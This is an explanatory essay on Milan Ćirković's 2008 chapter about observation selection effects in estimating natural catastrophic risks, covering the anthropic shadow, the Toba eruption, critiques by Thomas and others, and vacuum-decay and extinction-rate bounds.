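# Ćirković on observation selection effects and global catastrophic risks

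## The chapter and its model of the bias

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain someone able to observe them. Suppose a reporter tries to learn how dangerous mountaineering is by interviewing retired climbers. None of them will have died in a fall, whether falls kill one climber in a thousand or half of them, because the reporter can interview only survivors. In 2008 the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that estimates of the largest natural risks have the same bias. Scientists estimate the danger of asteroid impacts and giant eruptions largely from how often they happened before, but a catastrophe that kills all observers leaves nobody to count it. Survivors who estimate the risk from their own past will therefore tend to underestimate it. Ćirković called this the anthropic overconfidence bias, where "anthropic" means only that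 the bias has to do with the existence of observers.

Ćirković makes the argument in *Observation selection effects and global catastrophic risks*, chapter 6 of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which he edited with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In the book, specialists discuss hazards from comets to nuclear terrorism, and some opening chapters, including this one, cover method. Ćirković was at the time a research associate of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade and a professor of cosmology at the University of Novi Sad. Much of his chapter concerns other puzzles about observers (the doomsday argument, Fermi's paradox, the simulation argument). Section 6.2 covers past catastrophes and reworks an article he had published the year before.

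In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) argued against supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, the view that complex life is very uncommon in the galaxy. They hold that Earth had enough catastrophes to clear space for new kinds of animal, but too few to wipe out life or keep it at the level of microbes. For example, the object whose impact ended the age of the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago was 10 to 20 kilometres across, and if it had been much smaller or much larger, there would be no humans today. Rare-Earth supporters see this as a stroke of luck that few planets would share. Ćirković replied that observers on any planet will find that its history is compatible with their existence, so Earth's history cannot show whether such histories are rare, and only evidence from other planetary systems can. He pointed to Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star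 whose disc of debris may hold ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the Solar System's, although the star seems to be about twice as old as the Sun.

In the chapter, Ćirković applies the same reasoning to risk. He argues against the view that existential disasters need not worry us much because none has happened in the last thousand or even million years.

### The one-event model

Ćirković quantified the bias with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Each hypothesis's prior probability is multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed evidence if the hypothesis is true. Dividing that product by the sum of the products for all the hypotheses gives the revised probability. A hypothesis becomes more probable when the evidence is more likely under it than under its rivals.

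The model covers one stretch of past time and one possible catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption. P is the chance that the eruption occurs in that time. Q is the chance that observers survive it or still arise after it. The evidence is that we exist now.

If the eruption occurred, which had probability P, the likelihood of our existing is Q, and the product is PQ. If it did not occur, which had probability 1 − P, the model takes our existence as certain, so the likelihood is 1 and the product is 1 − P. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives

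P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This fraction can never exceed P. The denominator minus Q equals (1 − P)(1 − Q), which is never negative, so the denominator is at least Q and the fraction is at most P. The fraction equals P only if the catastrophe is harmless to observers (Q = 1) or if P is 0 or 1. Otherwise, the catastrophe occurs in a smaller share of the histories that end in observers than of all histories.

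Suppose P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1 for a thousand planets like Earth. The eruption strikes 500 of them, and 50 of those have observers afterwards. The other 500 also have observers. Of the 550 inhabited planets, 50 have the eruption in their past, which is 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times what the inhabitants would estimate from their histories. The chapter gives only the algebra. The numbers come from the 2007 article, where P is the chance of an eruption at least as large as that of Toba, in Sumatra, during about a million years of human evolution. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses the same numbers.

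The factor of 5.5 is the article's overconfidence parameter, P divided by the probability in the formula, or (1 − P + PQ)/Q. It depends mostly on how lethal the event is. With P at 0.5, a Q of 0.5 gives a factor of only 1.5, while a Q of 0.01 gives 50.5. The factor also rises as the event becomes rarer, but never above 1/Q. With Q at 0.1, lowering P to 0.01 raises it to 9.9. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without bound. Ćirković concluded that the past provides no information about events that nobody could survive, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different physical state.

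The chapter's text defines Q as the probability of human extinction, but the formulas need it to be the probability of survival. Under the chapter's definition, the formula would give less bias for deadlier events. An eruption that kills everyone nine times out of ten would have a Q of 0.9, and survivors would find it in their past almost as often as it really occurs (9 times in 19, against a true chance of 1 in 2). Ćirković's later remarks also treat Q as the chance of survival, since Q = 0 describes an event that humanity has no chance of surviving and a larger 1 − Q means a stronger catastrophic stress. The 2007 article has the right definition, so he probably introduced the mistake when he reworked the text.

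The model also assumes that observers are certain to appear if the catastrophe does not happen, and this assumption matters more than the slip. The dinosaur impact is a counterexample from Ćirković's own article, since without it there would be no humans now. If observers arise with probability R when there is no catastrophe, the formula becomes PQ / (PQ + (1 − P)R). Survivors' histories then contain too few catastrophes, as Ćirković says, if Q is smaller than R, but too many if Q is larger. He was aware of this, but in both texts he set the complication aside to keep the model simple. In a footnote to the article, he allowed that any observer will find enough upheaval in her planet's past to have driven evolution, even if the usual rate is much lower than Earth's record suggests. So for ancient events that shaped the course of evolution, the bias could lead to either underestimation or overestimation.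 The claim of underestimation is safest for recent events, which could have killed humans but were not needed for humans to evolve.

The formula gives the share of surviving histories that contain the catastrophe. That figure is correct as a description of the past, and the error comes only from treating it as P and projecting it forward. Ćirković's *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, a popular version of the argument, describes this as a broken symmetry, because an impact big enough to have prevented our existence cannot lie in our past but can lie in our future. Later critics have objected that our survival is also evidence about P itself, which the model takes as given.

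### From the traces to the true chances

Real hazards come in all sizes, so the chapter moves from a single probability to a pair of distributions. The a priori distribution consists of the true chances of events of each severity, as nature sets them. The a posteriori distribution consists of the frequencies that scientists reconstruct from surviving traces. The names are a little unfortunate, because the a priori distribution is nobody's opinion before seeing the evidence. It is a physical fact about asteroids or magma, and only this distribution is of use for prediction. For three of his hazards Ćirković set the two side by side:

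| Hazard | Basis of the true chances (a priori) | Traces of past events (a posteriori) |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts | Near-Earth objects and comets that cross Earth's orbit | Craters, glasses formed by shock |
| Supervolcanoes | Volcanic hot spots and their activity | Calderas, ash, ice cores |
| Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts | Stars that will explode, and their motion near the Sun | Chemical anomalies in rock and ice, remnants of explosions |

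Getting from the right-hand column to the middle one takes several corrections, most of them familiar. For instance, erosion wears away old craters, so a simple count underestimates impacts in the distant past. Geologists correct for this, but Ćirković objects that they usually stop there and don't correct for observation selection effects.

He described that correction with a diagram of time against severity. Events above a line on the diagram, the "anthropic compatibility boundary", would have left no observers today, so the record can only hold events from below it. The boundary depends on the date as well as the size of an event, because a planet may need a long time to recover, and the most severe events may require the longest recovery. Bodies hundreds of kilometres across may have melted Earth's entire crust several times very early in its history, and observers still evolved, but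 one such impact in the last million years would have left none today. Ćirković and colleagues later called the possible events above the line the "anthropic shadow".

Ćirković applied this scheme only to natural hazards, because he saw no clear way to treat nuclear war or the misuse of biotechnology statistically. He also set three conditions. The hazard must be destructive enough, at least at its most severe, to threaten the existence of observers, since otherwise the boundary has no effect. It must be random as far as anyone can tell. And it must leave traces on Earth or nearby from which one can estimate a rate. He listed four hazards that qualify: impacts by asteroids and comets, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby supernovae or gamma-ray bursts, and extremely strong solar flares.

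How much the bias matters for each hazard depends on whether scientists can estimate its true chances without relying on Earth's own history. They can for impacts, because the Moon has been under much the same bombardment and erodes far more slowly, and astronomers can count asteroids directly. In their introduction to the book, Bostrom and Ćirković treat the asteroid threat as one where hard evidence constrains the estimates fairly strongly, which seems right. The correction therefore matters less for impacts, though Ćirković thought one could at least potentially use craters to test the bias. For exploding stars, astronomers can look at other galaxies similar to the Milky Way. He thought such outside evidence weakened the effect, and that local traces of these explosions were very hard to find anyway.

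Eruptions, by contrast, leave their record in the Earth. Ćirković thought supervolcanoes were perhaps the best example of a global catastrophe originating on Earth, and he cited the end-Permian extinction and the Toba eruption as evidence of their power. The extinction, about 251 million years ago, killed up to 96% of non-bacterial species by his figure, and he linked it to the vast eruptions that left the Siberian lava fields.

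### Toba

Toba, a volcano on Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago in what was probably the largest eruption humans have ever lived through. It produced some 2,800 to 5,300 cubic kilometres of material (measured as solid rock), about a thousand times as much as Pinatubo in 1991. In the chapter, Ćirković wrote that the eruption "probably reduced human population to approximately 1000 individuals", and he considered it perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened. He had been more careful a year earlier, when the article attributed the same figure to "at least one speculative hypothesis". According to that hypothesis, ash and sulphur caused a global volcanic winter, which explained signs of a population crash in human DNA.

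Archaeologists have since looked for physical evidence of the crash. At Dhaba in northern India, Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found the same stone-tool industry in layers from about 80,000 and about 65,000 years ago, with no significant change in technique across the eruption. Excavators at Shinfa-Metema 1 in north-west Ethiopia found evidence that people there lived through the eruption, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa*. These people seem to have turned to fishing, perhaps in pools that drought had cut off. The New York Times (2024) reported that the effects there appear to have lasted only a few years, after which the rains and game returned and fish bones became rare.

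None of this evidence shows directly how many people survived. The dates at Dhaba carry errors of about three thousand years, and if the local people had died out and others with similar tools had moved in a few centuries later, the layers might well look the same. The climate evidence is harder to dispute. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) studied mud from Lake Chala, a crater lake on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where a pale layer of algae forms in the main dry season and a dark layer forms in the rest of the year. Toba's ash lies near the top of a dark layer, which puts the eruption in the northern winter and let them trace its aftermath season by season. They found one dry season in which the water mixed unusually deeply, a sign of cooling at the surface, followed by poor rains. The lake returned to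 a calmer state within two years. Their best maximum estimate of the cooling is about 0.5°C. They conclude that the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa, but they make an exception for regions that lay under thick ash, including parts of India.

To study the genetic crash, geneticists estimate past changes in effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals that would account for the diversity in living people's genomes. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population*, which drew on fourteen genomes, found that every group declined at some point between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago, but by very different amounts. The Khoisan of southern Africa fell to 74% of their earlier peak and the Yoruba of West Africa to 31%, while the ancestors of Europeans and Asians fell to 9% and 8%. A volcanic winter that left only a thousand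 people alive worldwide should have reduced the Khoisan far more. The pattern fits better with small groups leaving Africa and carrying only part of its diversity with them. *Indigenous Arabs are descendants of the earliest split from ancient Eurasian populations* puts the low point for non-Africans about 60,000 years ago, well after Toba, and attributes it to the migration out of Africa. The range of these estimates is wide enough to include the eruption, so they do not rule out that Toba contributed to the decline.

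Some archaeologists still think the Toba eruption affected human settlement. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in the settlement of south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after it, and names Toba as a possible key factor. A local extinction there is compatible with a mild effect in Africa. It would not show that only a thousand people survived worldwide, a figure that now has little support.

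The algebra of the one-event model does not depend on Toba, but the worked example partly does. A Q of 0.1 was meant for an eruption of Toba's size or slightly larger, and if people in Africa hardly noticed Toba, 0.1 is much too low for an eruption of that size. If Q is 0.9 instead and P is still 0.5, the factor drops from 5.5 to less than 1.1. Survivors should be wary of setting Q high merely because they survived. A measured cooling of half a degree is better evidence because it indicates how severe the eruption's effects were, although it too comes from the one Toba eruption that people survived to study.

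Ćirković's main lesson is a warning against concluding that life on Earth and our humanoid ancestors must be resilient because they survived. Even if life died out on the vast majority of Earth-like planets before intelligence evolved, we would still find ourselves on one of the exceptions. For some existential risks, he wrote, "our past success provides no ground for expecting success in the future".

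## Does survival hide risk or show that it is low?

The one-event model shows what survivors will find in their past if P is known, but real survivors know their past, more or less, and want to learn P. In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues took a step towards estimating P from the past in a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Much of the paper, including the overconfidence parameter, repeats his earlier work, but the name "anthropic shadow", a plot of real craters and a model of a series of possible disasters were new.

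### The crater plot

The plot shows the size of known impact craters against their age, using 2010 data from the Earth Impact Database. The corner for large, recent craters is empty. The one clear outlier is the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, left by the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Ćirković and colleagues offered the plot as a possible illustration of the shadow.

But that corner could easily be empty without an anthropic shadow, because large impacts are rare and the recent past is short. If impacts as big as Chicxulub come once in 100 million years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 65 million years since the last one is about one half, even on a planet whose inhabitants could survive anything. Erosion also adds to the apparent slope. It wears away small craters first, so the old craters that remain tend to be large, and the typical size falls towards the present.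 The plot seems to use the craters in the database without correcting for this, and many of their ages are poorly known.

A comparison with the Moon would be a better test. If large recent impacts were missing on Earth but not on the Moon, the shadow would be a good explanation. Ćirković and colleagues did not think this comparison was possible yet, because scientists could not date enough lunar craters precisely and most of the large ones come from an unusually heavy bombardment about 3.8 to 4 billion years ago, which is a poor guide to normal impact rates. So the plot is compatible with a shadow but provides little evidence for one.

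### A series of possible disasters

In the paper's larger model, a planet passes through N periods. A disaster occurs in each period with probability α, and each disaster kills all observers with probability β. (So α corresponds to P, and 1 − β to Q.) Observers who are still there at the end count k disasters in their past. The probability of k disasters, none of them lethal, is

C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N − k) (1 − β)^k

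where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N periods had a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which treats all values of α and β between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Averaging the expression over all those values gives 1/((N + 1)(k + 1)), the total probability of the evidence. Bayes's theorem then requires dividing the expression by this total, which means multiplying it by (N + 1)(k + 1).

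Equation 9 divides by (N + 1)(k + 1) instead of multiplying by it. With N = 4 and k = 2, a case the paper plots, the printed formula gives probabilities that add up to 1/225 when they should add up to 1. This slip shrinks every value by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the shape of the result.

The more interesting thing about the formula is what it implies for α alone, which the paper does not work out. Lethality enters only through (1 − β)^k, and α does not appear in that term. Averaging over β turns the term into the constant 1/(k + 1), and what remains is

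P(α | k disasters, survival) = (N + 1) C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N − k)

Someone who flips a coin of unknown bias N times and sees k heads gets the same formula for the chance of heads, with a mean of (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is close to the observed frequency k/N when N is large. The result also holds for any fixed β, and for any prior on which α and β are independent. However deadly the disasters are, survivors have no reason to adjust their estimate of the disaster rate upwards. If they find no disasters in four periods, their estimate should fall from 1/2 to 1/6.

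Ćirković and colleagues correctly say that α and β will be "strongly biased" among survivors. The chance that a planet still has observers after N periods is (1 − αβ)^N, so survivors live disproportionately on planets where disasters are rare or mild. But this gives survivors reason to think their own planet is fairly safe.

### Jack, Jill and the dog

The philosopher Teruji Thomas came to the same result by asking what evidence survivors have. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, he argued that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. In his main case, Supervolcano, one person lives on Earth in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack is the nth person, for some large n. He knows Q, and he can see from the geological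 record that eruptions, none of them fatal, preceded a fraction f of the generations so far. Thomas thinks Jack should become confident that P is close to f, and defends this by starting with a case about a coin and changing one thing at a time.

Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias many times, gets heads in a fraction f of the flips, and uncontroversially concludes that the chance of heads is close to f. Suppose Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who barks with probability 1 − Q each time she sees heads, and that she never barks. If Jacob had not counted the heads, her silence would suggest that there were few. But given the count, the chance of silence is Q raised to the number of heads, whatever the coin's bias, so Jacob learns nothing more about the coin from her silence.

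A bark corresponds to a fatal eruption, except that a fatal eruption also reduces the number of people who ever live. To test whether this difference matters, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where nobody faces a risk of extinction. She studies Earth and learns what Jack knows about its eruptions. Thomas argues that she too should put P close to f. This step is the most disputable, because some theories of how to reason about one's own existence make the number of people relevant.

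The last step is from Jill to Jack. Jill, unlike Jack, could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth. But they can agree on the whole history of both planets, including the fact that Jack and Jill both exist. Their knowledge then differs only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". For a shadow to apply only to Jack, "I am Jack" would have to be more likely at some values of P than at others, even given all the shared evidence. Thomas sees no reason why it would be. In his view, what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence.

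Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post marked "extremely uncertain", had made much the same point using the example of a catastrophe that sometimes turns the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, but once they have counted those catastrophes, they can ignore the colour of the sky when estimating the rate. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that such inferences apply to any set of things that has gone through an uncertain selection, not just to observers.

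Thomas argues that two misleading analogies make the anthropic shadow seem plausible. In one, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing about smaller fish, just as Jack supposedly learns nothing about fatal eruptions. But this assumes that the size of the holes is unrelated to which fish are in the pond. If Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that there are no small fish, even though she could not have caught one.

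The other analogy is survivorship bias. David looks for 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet because he looked only for survivors, like the reporter who interviewed retired climbers. If he had picked the same people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, he would have had good evidence for the diet. Knowing that everyone in a sample survived does not settle which of these situations Jack is in. Nobody chose Earth for him by searching the universe for a planet with survivors, but he did not pick it in advance either, so Thomas relies on the comparison with Jill.

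### Two rates compared

Numbers make it easier to see how a biased record can still be a good guide. The following example is an illustration and does not come from Thomas's paper. Suppose that Q is 0.1, that eleven periods have passed, and that the survivors find one eruption in their past. They want to know whether P is 1/2 or 1/11. Imagine 100,000 planets with each rate:

| | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 | Odds |
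|---|---|---|---|
| Planets with observers after 11 periods | about 139 | about 39,100 | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| Share of those with exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Planets with observers and exactly one eruption | about 54 | about 3,855 | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

On the dangerous planets, survivors typically find about one eruption in eleven periods, although the true chance was one in two per period. The factor of 5.5 is therefore correct. But people who know only that they have survived with one eruption in their past are far more likely to be on one of the 3,855 safer planets than on one of the 54 dangerous ones. Jacob would get the same odds of 72 to 1 from one head in eleven flips. Once survivors have counted the eruption, the fact that they survived doesn't change these odds, because the chance of living through one eruption is 0.1 on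 both kinds of planet.

Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect. A negative result from a reliable medical test is strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but a doctor who was nearly certain of the disease beforehand may reasonably still suspect it. Similarly, the single eruption favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1. Ćirković and colleagues recognised this but left out the much stronger evidence for the lower rate that the survivors already had from being alive.

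Inhabitants of the 54 dangerous planets will be wrong about their planet. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (October 2026) points out that Bayesian inference has never guaranteed a good answer for every possible set of data. In anthropic problems, however, somebody may actually have the misleading data, which are only hypothetical in ordinary problems.

Will Howard raised a practical version of the worry in the discussion under Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which linked to Thomas's paper. In Howard's game, players draw balls from a jar, putting each ball back, and a red ball means extinction. After many rounds, the survivors may draw once more or accept a fixed 10% risk of extinction instead. They have seen only green balls, so they will all choose to draw, even if a fifth of the balls are red. This looks like a predictable error, but Howard withdrew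 the objection after simulating the game. He found that jars with many red balls leave few survivors to make the mistake, and that ordinary updating on survival was the best strategy in that game.

### Many planets

Anyone arguing for the bias needs a reason to discard the 281 to 1 ratio. A simple one would be that we should treat our own existence as certain, since nobody can observe the alternative. Crisford tests this idea with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If the player learns nothing from surviving, they have no reason not to swap guns before a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, and players who swap survive both about once in a thousand. Jonas Moss, a commenter who had defended treating existence as certain, came to agree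 that it looks incoherent to treat it that way when learning about a risk but not when acting on it.

The best defence of the anthropic shadow supposes that the universe contains a vast number of planets like Earth, all with the same unknown P. Some observers will then survive eleven periods whether P is 1/2 or 1/11, so the existence of survivors isn't evidence for either value. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of all actual observers in one's reference class, the group one counts oneself as belonging to. If that class is everyone alive after eleven periods, 39% of its members have exactly one eruption in their past when P is 1/2, compared with 10% when P is 1/11. The evidence therefore favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1 and nothing offsets this, so the anthropic shadow is real in this case.

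The self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, removes this effect. After eleven periods, the lower rate leaves 281 times as many inhabited planets as the higher one, so SIA restores the 281 to 1 ratio and the final odds return to 72 to 1 for the lower rate.

Even SSA yields the shadow only with a very narrow reference class. If the class also includes everyone who lived in the earlier periods, the calculation must include the chance of living as late as the eleventh, which few people do when P is 1/2. If every surviving planet has the same constant population, the odds in the example are about 13 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. Crisford attributes this kind of gap between SSA and SIA to the doomsday argument, a separate argument that humanity's end is nearer than it seems. He also doubts that anyone could define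 the narrow class outside a toy model. It might contain observers 4.5 billion years into their planet's history, or 3.7 billion years into the history of life, or 100,000 years after the first language. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument because it depends too heavily on the choice of reference class. Crisford thinks the shadow, which Bostrom helped to name, fails for the same reason.

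With a broad reference class, extra planets make little difference. In a comment on Rose's post, Trammell considered a single planet that lasts at most two years, with an annual extinction risk equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. After one safe year, SSA and SIA both lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. Lukas Finnveden replied that with two such planets, SSA lowers it only to 38.5%. He at first took the difference to be a small anthropic shadow, but Trammell attributed it to the doomsday argument, which Finnveden found convincing. Finnveden also noted that the 2010 paper never mentions SSA or reference classes, so it can hardly be read as an argument for the narrow class.

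Finnveden also points out that SSA and SIA agree if the universe contains both dangerous and safe planets, as in the table, because a random survivor will usually be on a safe one. The shadow therefore arises only if the rate of catastrophe is unknown but the same everywhere, which limits the defence further. The decay of empty space might have such a rate, since it would depend on the laws of physics. Volcanic activity presumably varies from planet to planet, so supervolcanoes, the chapter's main example, are a poor case for the defence.

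Thomas would rather not let ordinary reasoning about chance depend on either rule. He imagines that Jacob has forgotten who he is and knows only that the world contains either 10 people or 100. Learning "I am Jacob" then favours the smaller world by a factor of ten, since his chance of being Jacob was one in ten there and one in a hundred in the larger world. So if a coin flip affects how many people will live, Jacob cannot in general give heads its known chance both before and after he learns his name. Thomas wants him to do so afterwards, when he knows who he is, as people normally do. For the person who has forgotten everything, he would "let the chips fall where they may". This is a choice of premise, and Thomas expects it to be controversial. Still, it seems better than a premise that would require geologists to know how many inhabited planets there are before they could learn anything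 from a quiet record.

According to Trammell, the longer Earth's safe history, the stronger the evidence that Earth is hospitable, but it would be confused to infer that planets in general are. Ćirković's reply to the rare-Earth supporters therefore still holds, but the same reasoning becomes a problem when he applies it to the risk on Earth itself.

The two sides disagree most when Q is 0, meaning that nobody could survive a catastrophe. Eleven quiet periods then favour a P of 1/11 over a P of 1/2 by about 718 to 1 on Thomas's reasoning, but favour neither value under SSA with the narrow class. Thomas grants that an observed frequency of zero is probably too low an estimate of P, since P cannot be less than zero, but says the same is true of the frequency of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. Trammell compares the situation to a place where it has never rained,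 in which the chance of rain is not zero but looks smaller with every dry day.

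## Estimating events that nobody could survive

Vacuum decay is the standard example of a catastrophe with Q = 0. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could form and spread at close to the speed of light. Particles inside the bubble would have different properties, and no known form of matter would survive.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

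Particle colliders concentrate a great deal of energy in a tiny space, and in the early 1980s physicists began to ask whether this could start a bubble. Hut and Rees (1983) argued in *How stable is our vacuum?* that it could not. According to Ćirković's chapter, their reason was that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with far more energy than colliders could reach in the near future, and both still exist. If the natural chance of a disaster were, for example, 10^−50 a year, a thousandfold increase from a collider would hardly matter.

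Hut and Rees relied on a much larger sample than the Earth and Moon. They calculated that our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us, has survived about 100,000 cosmic-ray collisions at energies of 10^11 GeV or more. That is about seven million times the design energy of proton collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Hut later explained in *Vacuum Stability* that collisions in the Earth's atmosphere reach only about a million GeV, which future accelerators might exceed. Two cosmic rays that hit each other in space can reach 100,000 times that energy.

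Ćirković objected that no observer will find such a disaster in their past light cone, whether they are common or rare. Using the larger sample does not avoid this objection, because a bubble that formed in that region would have reached us by now, or very nearly.

But the argument also compares colliders with cosmic rays, a comparison that does not rely on our survival as evidence. Ćirković and colleagues accepted in 2010 that any conceivable accelerator would produce far fewer risky collisions than cosmic rays do. So colliders add almost nothing to the risk if vacuum decay is rare in nature, and if it is common, we are in great danger with or without them. Hut and Rees needed the evidence of our survival only to show that vacuum decay is rare.

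Ćirković and colleagues also accused CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), of repeating the error, because it appeals to how long the solar system has lasted. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated in the report that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10^31 in the visible universe. They concluded from "the continued existence of the Universe" that such collisions do not produce vacuum bubbles, so the accusation is fair for vacuum decay.

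This criticism is mostly unfair for the other dangers in the report. One is that a collider might make a microscopic black hole that swallows the Earth. The Earth's survival is weak evidence against this, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and, if uncharged, could pass straight through the planet. One made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would not have lasted nearly as long as they have, and their final explosions would have been highly visible. Astronomers could have seen this happen to distant stars and survived to report it, so observation selection does not bias the evidence from these stars' survival.

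The same goes for strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of the same. If collisions in interstellar space made strangelets, they would have gathered in new stars and blown them up, and nobody has seen such explosions. This assumes that strangelets last long enough to reach those stars. Ellis and colleagues also mention the survival of the Earth and the Sun. Ćirković's objection applies to that evidence, because we would not have survived the loss of either, but most of their case does not depend on it.

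### The late formation of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, sought an upper limit on the natural rate of such disasters that did not rely on our survival. For black holes and strangelets, they also used evidence from other planets and stars. If another planet in the solar system had collapsed, astronomers would still detect the pull of its mass, and many stars have survived for more than 10 billion years. This evidence does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would expand at about the speed of light and we would see the destruction only as it reached us.

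For vacuum decay they used the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose that any given region of space is at constant risk, with an average of τ years before a bubble destroys it. The chance that the region is still intact at time t after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ). If a planet forms at time t_p and observers need a further time t_o to evolve, the chance that they ever appear is proportional to

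e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ)

Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that evolution takes about as long on late planets as on early ones. The second factor then affects all planets equally, so they did not need to know how long evolution usually takes. The first factor, e^(−t_p/τ), favours planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by this factor and rescaled the result to add up to 1. This gave them the proportion of observers who should find themselves on planets of each age, for any value of τ.

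The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Ćirković cites an estimate that Earth-like planets are on average 1.8 billion years older than ours. If τ were 1 billion years, a region would be about 60 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than to last 5 billion, and almost all observers would live on planets older than the Earth. If τ were 2.5 billion years, 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours or later. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore rejected values of τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99% and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They summarised this as at most about one sterilisation per billion years.

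In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2005) argued that the method contained a fundamental error. An asteroid or a black hole can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so a late planet is just as likely as an early one to last long enough for observers to evolve, and the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. Kent's objection is correct for most of the disasters that Tegmark and Bostrom discuss, but not for vacuum decay, because a bubble that arrived before the Earth formed would have prevented it from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for help in finding loopholes and need the Earth's date only for vacuum decay.

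Thomas instead objects that Tegmark and Bostrom take the evolution of observers as given when they ask what the Earth's late formation adds. He thinks the existence of observers is itself strong evidence about τ. The full evidence is that no bubble has arrived in 13.7 billion years, that the Earth formed after about 9.1 billion years, and that observers took about another 4.5 billion years to appear. The time planets and observers take to appear, if nothing destroys them first, does not depend on τ, so the likelihood of this evidence depends on τ only through the factor e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years.

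This falls to 5% when τ is 13.7 billion years divided by the natural logarithm of 20, or just over 4.5 billion years, compared with 2.5 billion by Tegmark and Bostrom's method. At 1% and 0.1%, the same formula gives about 3 billion and 2 billion years, while their method gives 1.6 billion and 1.1 billion. The 4.5 billion figure resembles the Earth's age only by coincidence. Thomas mistakenly calls 13.7 billion years the age of the Earth rather than the age of the universe.

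Since vacuum decay may have the same rate everywhere, people who accept SSA with a narrow reference class will reject Thomas's larger figure, but they can still use Tegmark and Bostrom's. The two figures differ by less than a factor of two. Tegmark and Bostrom had worried that bubbles might sterilise a typical region every 10,000 years, since our survival doesn't exclude this, but both methods rule out such a high rate.

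### 200,000 years of human survival

Members of a species cannot find its extinction in their past, even from less exotic causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. They assumed a constant extinction rate of μ per year, which makes the chance of surviving t years e^(−μt). Fossils show that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be 10% if μ were 1 in 87,000, and about one in a million if μ were 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the annual risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

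These percentages are likelihoods, so someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could still believe the rate is high. But the starting date is conservative. A fossil from Morocco may extend the record to 315,000 years, which would lower the 10% bound to 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

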